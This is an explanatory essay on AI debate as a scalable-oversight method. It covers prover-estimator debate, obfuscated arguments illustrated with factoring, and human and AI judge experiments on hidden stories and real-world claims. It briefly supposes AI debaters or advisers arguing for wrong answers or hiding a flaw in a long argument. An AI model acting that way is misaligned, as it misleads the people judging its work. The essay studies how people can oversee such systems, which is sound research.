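*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses factoring to illustrate the problem. Suppose a 300-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A claimant says the number is prime because nothing from 2 up to its square root divides it, then splits this range into ten parts and says that none of them contains a factor.

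Exactly one of these ten statements is false. The challenger knows this but can't find out which one without factoring the number, which neither debater can do. If the challenger guesses, the claimant splits the chosen part into ten again, so the challenger would have to guess right about 150 times in a row to reach the factor. With the primes up to 100, the challenger won because it could count the primes in each half itself.

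In this example the challenger could present the quick test as a proof. In the physics debates the challenger had no such test to present. One debater said every step was sound, and the other said there must be a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge looked at was almost certainly correct. A long honest argument looks the same to a judge, so rejecting every argument that might contain a hidden flaw would mean rejecting many true conclusions.

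### Putting probabilities on the steps

In prover–estimator debate, the prover still splits its claim into smaller ones, but the challenger, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true, not find the false one. The prover must then pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

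In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the ten parts a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is, so it can't identify an estimate that is badly wrong. A part picked at random probably contains no factor, so its estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After the next split, the error is about 1 point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it exposes, so it gains very little from the obfuscated argument.

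To win, an honest prover must know the right answer to every smaller claim it uses. Its argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small.

Suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if two of those eight studies are wrong. If any two are equally likely to be the wrong ones, each study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 1,000 necessary steps fails if just one step is wrong. If that step is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, even though the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 1,000.

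Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate the less exact ones. Their method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, giving up completeness to keep soundness.

However, soundness holds only on average over many questions. The theorem guarantees that debaters trained in the right way will answer nearly all questions correctly, but not that the judge will reach the right verdict in any particular debate. The definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. Three of the authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. The paper leaves experiments to future work.

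### Debates about a hidden story

To test debate on people, researchers need questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't. The early studies created this gap by letting the debaters read a long story while limiting the judge's access to it. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges one or two turns of argument and a short time to read the story, and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy.

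In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story completely from the judge. Human debaters could quote from it, and the judge could question them and decide when to stop. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists differences that may explain this study's success: its debates were longer, and its judges knew less and could ask questions. It also reports that in later tests with AI debaters, human judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

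Judging a debate about a hidden story is unusually easy in one way, because the honest debater can often quote a sentence that settles the question and that anyone can understand. An expert in chemistry may have no such sentence to quote. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that most of the positive results come from studies that withheld the source from the judge, and that a judge who lacks a document is a poor stand-in for one who lacks expertise.

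One experiment used weaker AI models to judge debates on expert-level questions, with no information hidden. The judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time after an ordinary debate between two advisers. When the advisers could concede and were told to find exactly where they disagreed, the figure rose to 62.1 per cent. The experiment included no human judges and assumed that the advisers were trying to be honest. If both advisers settle on the same wrong answer, the judge will probably accept it.

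### Real claims and prior beliefs

Two later experiments used factual claims about the real world. In the first, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged statements about COVID-19. Half of these judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played either both debaters or a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. It could cite reference documents, and the judges could ask it questions over three rounds.

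The second experiment removed this advantage by giving the debaters no hidden text (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Claude Opus 4.5 used its own knowledge to debate little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. The experiments with people had 507 participants in all. In the basic version, each person read one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

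| Experiment | What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both experiments debate helped and the single adviser did not. But even after a debate, people were wrong about 30 per cent of the time in one experiment and 42 per cent in the other. The larger gain is also less impressive than it looks, because people in that group started below 50 per cent and random guessing would have raised their score too.

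The COVID-19 debates mainly helped people who were already right keep their correct answers. A single adviser led people with mainstream views to abandon a correct answer in 22.9 per cent of sessions, compared with 8.6 per cent of debate sessions. For sceptical people, debate's advantage over the adviser was 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is also much less accurate than a current chatbot would be on most factual questions. According to calculations from Rahman and colleagues' figures, people were right about 84 per cent of the time when the single adviser was right, and 37 per cent when it was wrong. People who saw a debate were right 70 per cent of the time. At those rates, debate does better only if the adviser is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off when ChatGPT argued both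 sides.

Carro and colleagues also tested ways to make the judges more reliable. Combining several judges' answers after they had read the debate, and giving more weight to confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. More confident judges tended to be right more often, but those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were still wrong a quarter of the time.

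Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A user who hands the judging to another model therefore needs to know how well that model judges debates.

### Disputes a non-expert can settle

None of these experiments made the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small step, as in the prime-counting example. The judges mostly compared two short persuasive cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how a narrower debate could go. One AI system writes a large software change, and another says that one function gives the wrong result. They trace the disagreement to a single call to a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can then look up which version is installed, without understanding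 the rest of the code.

A non-expert can settle a dispute like this because it ends in a fact they can look up. A dispute could also end in something else they can check, such as a sentence in a contract, a multiplication, or a split into three teams. The judge still needs a challenger that can find the error. Two copies of the same model may make the same error, and then neither will dispute it.

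Some disputes never reach a fact that a non-expert can check. The flaw may be impossible to locate, or the last step may itself need training, such as deciding whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. If two chatbots disagree about whether a leaflet warns against combining two drugs, a patient can read the leaflet, but the patient needs to ask a pharmacist if the chatbots disagree about whether the warning matters at the patient's dose.
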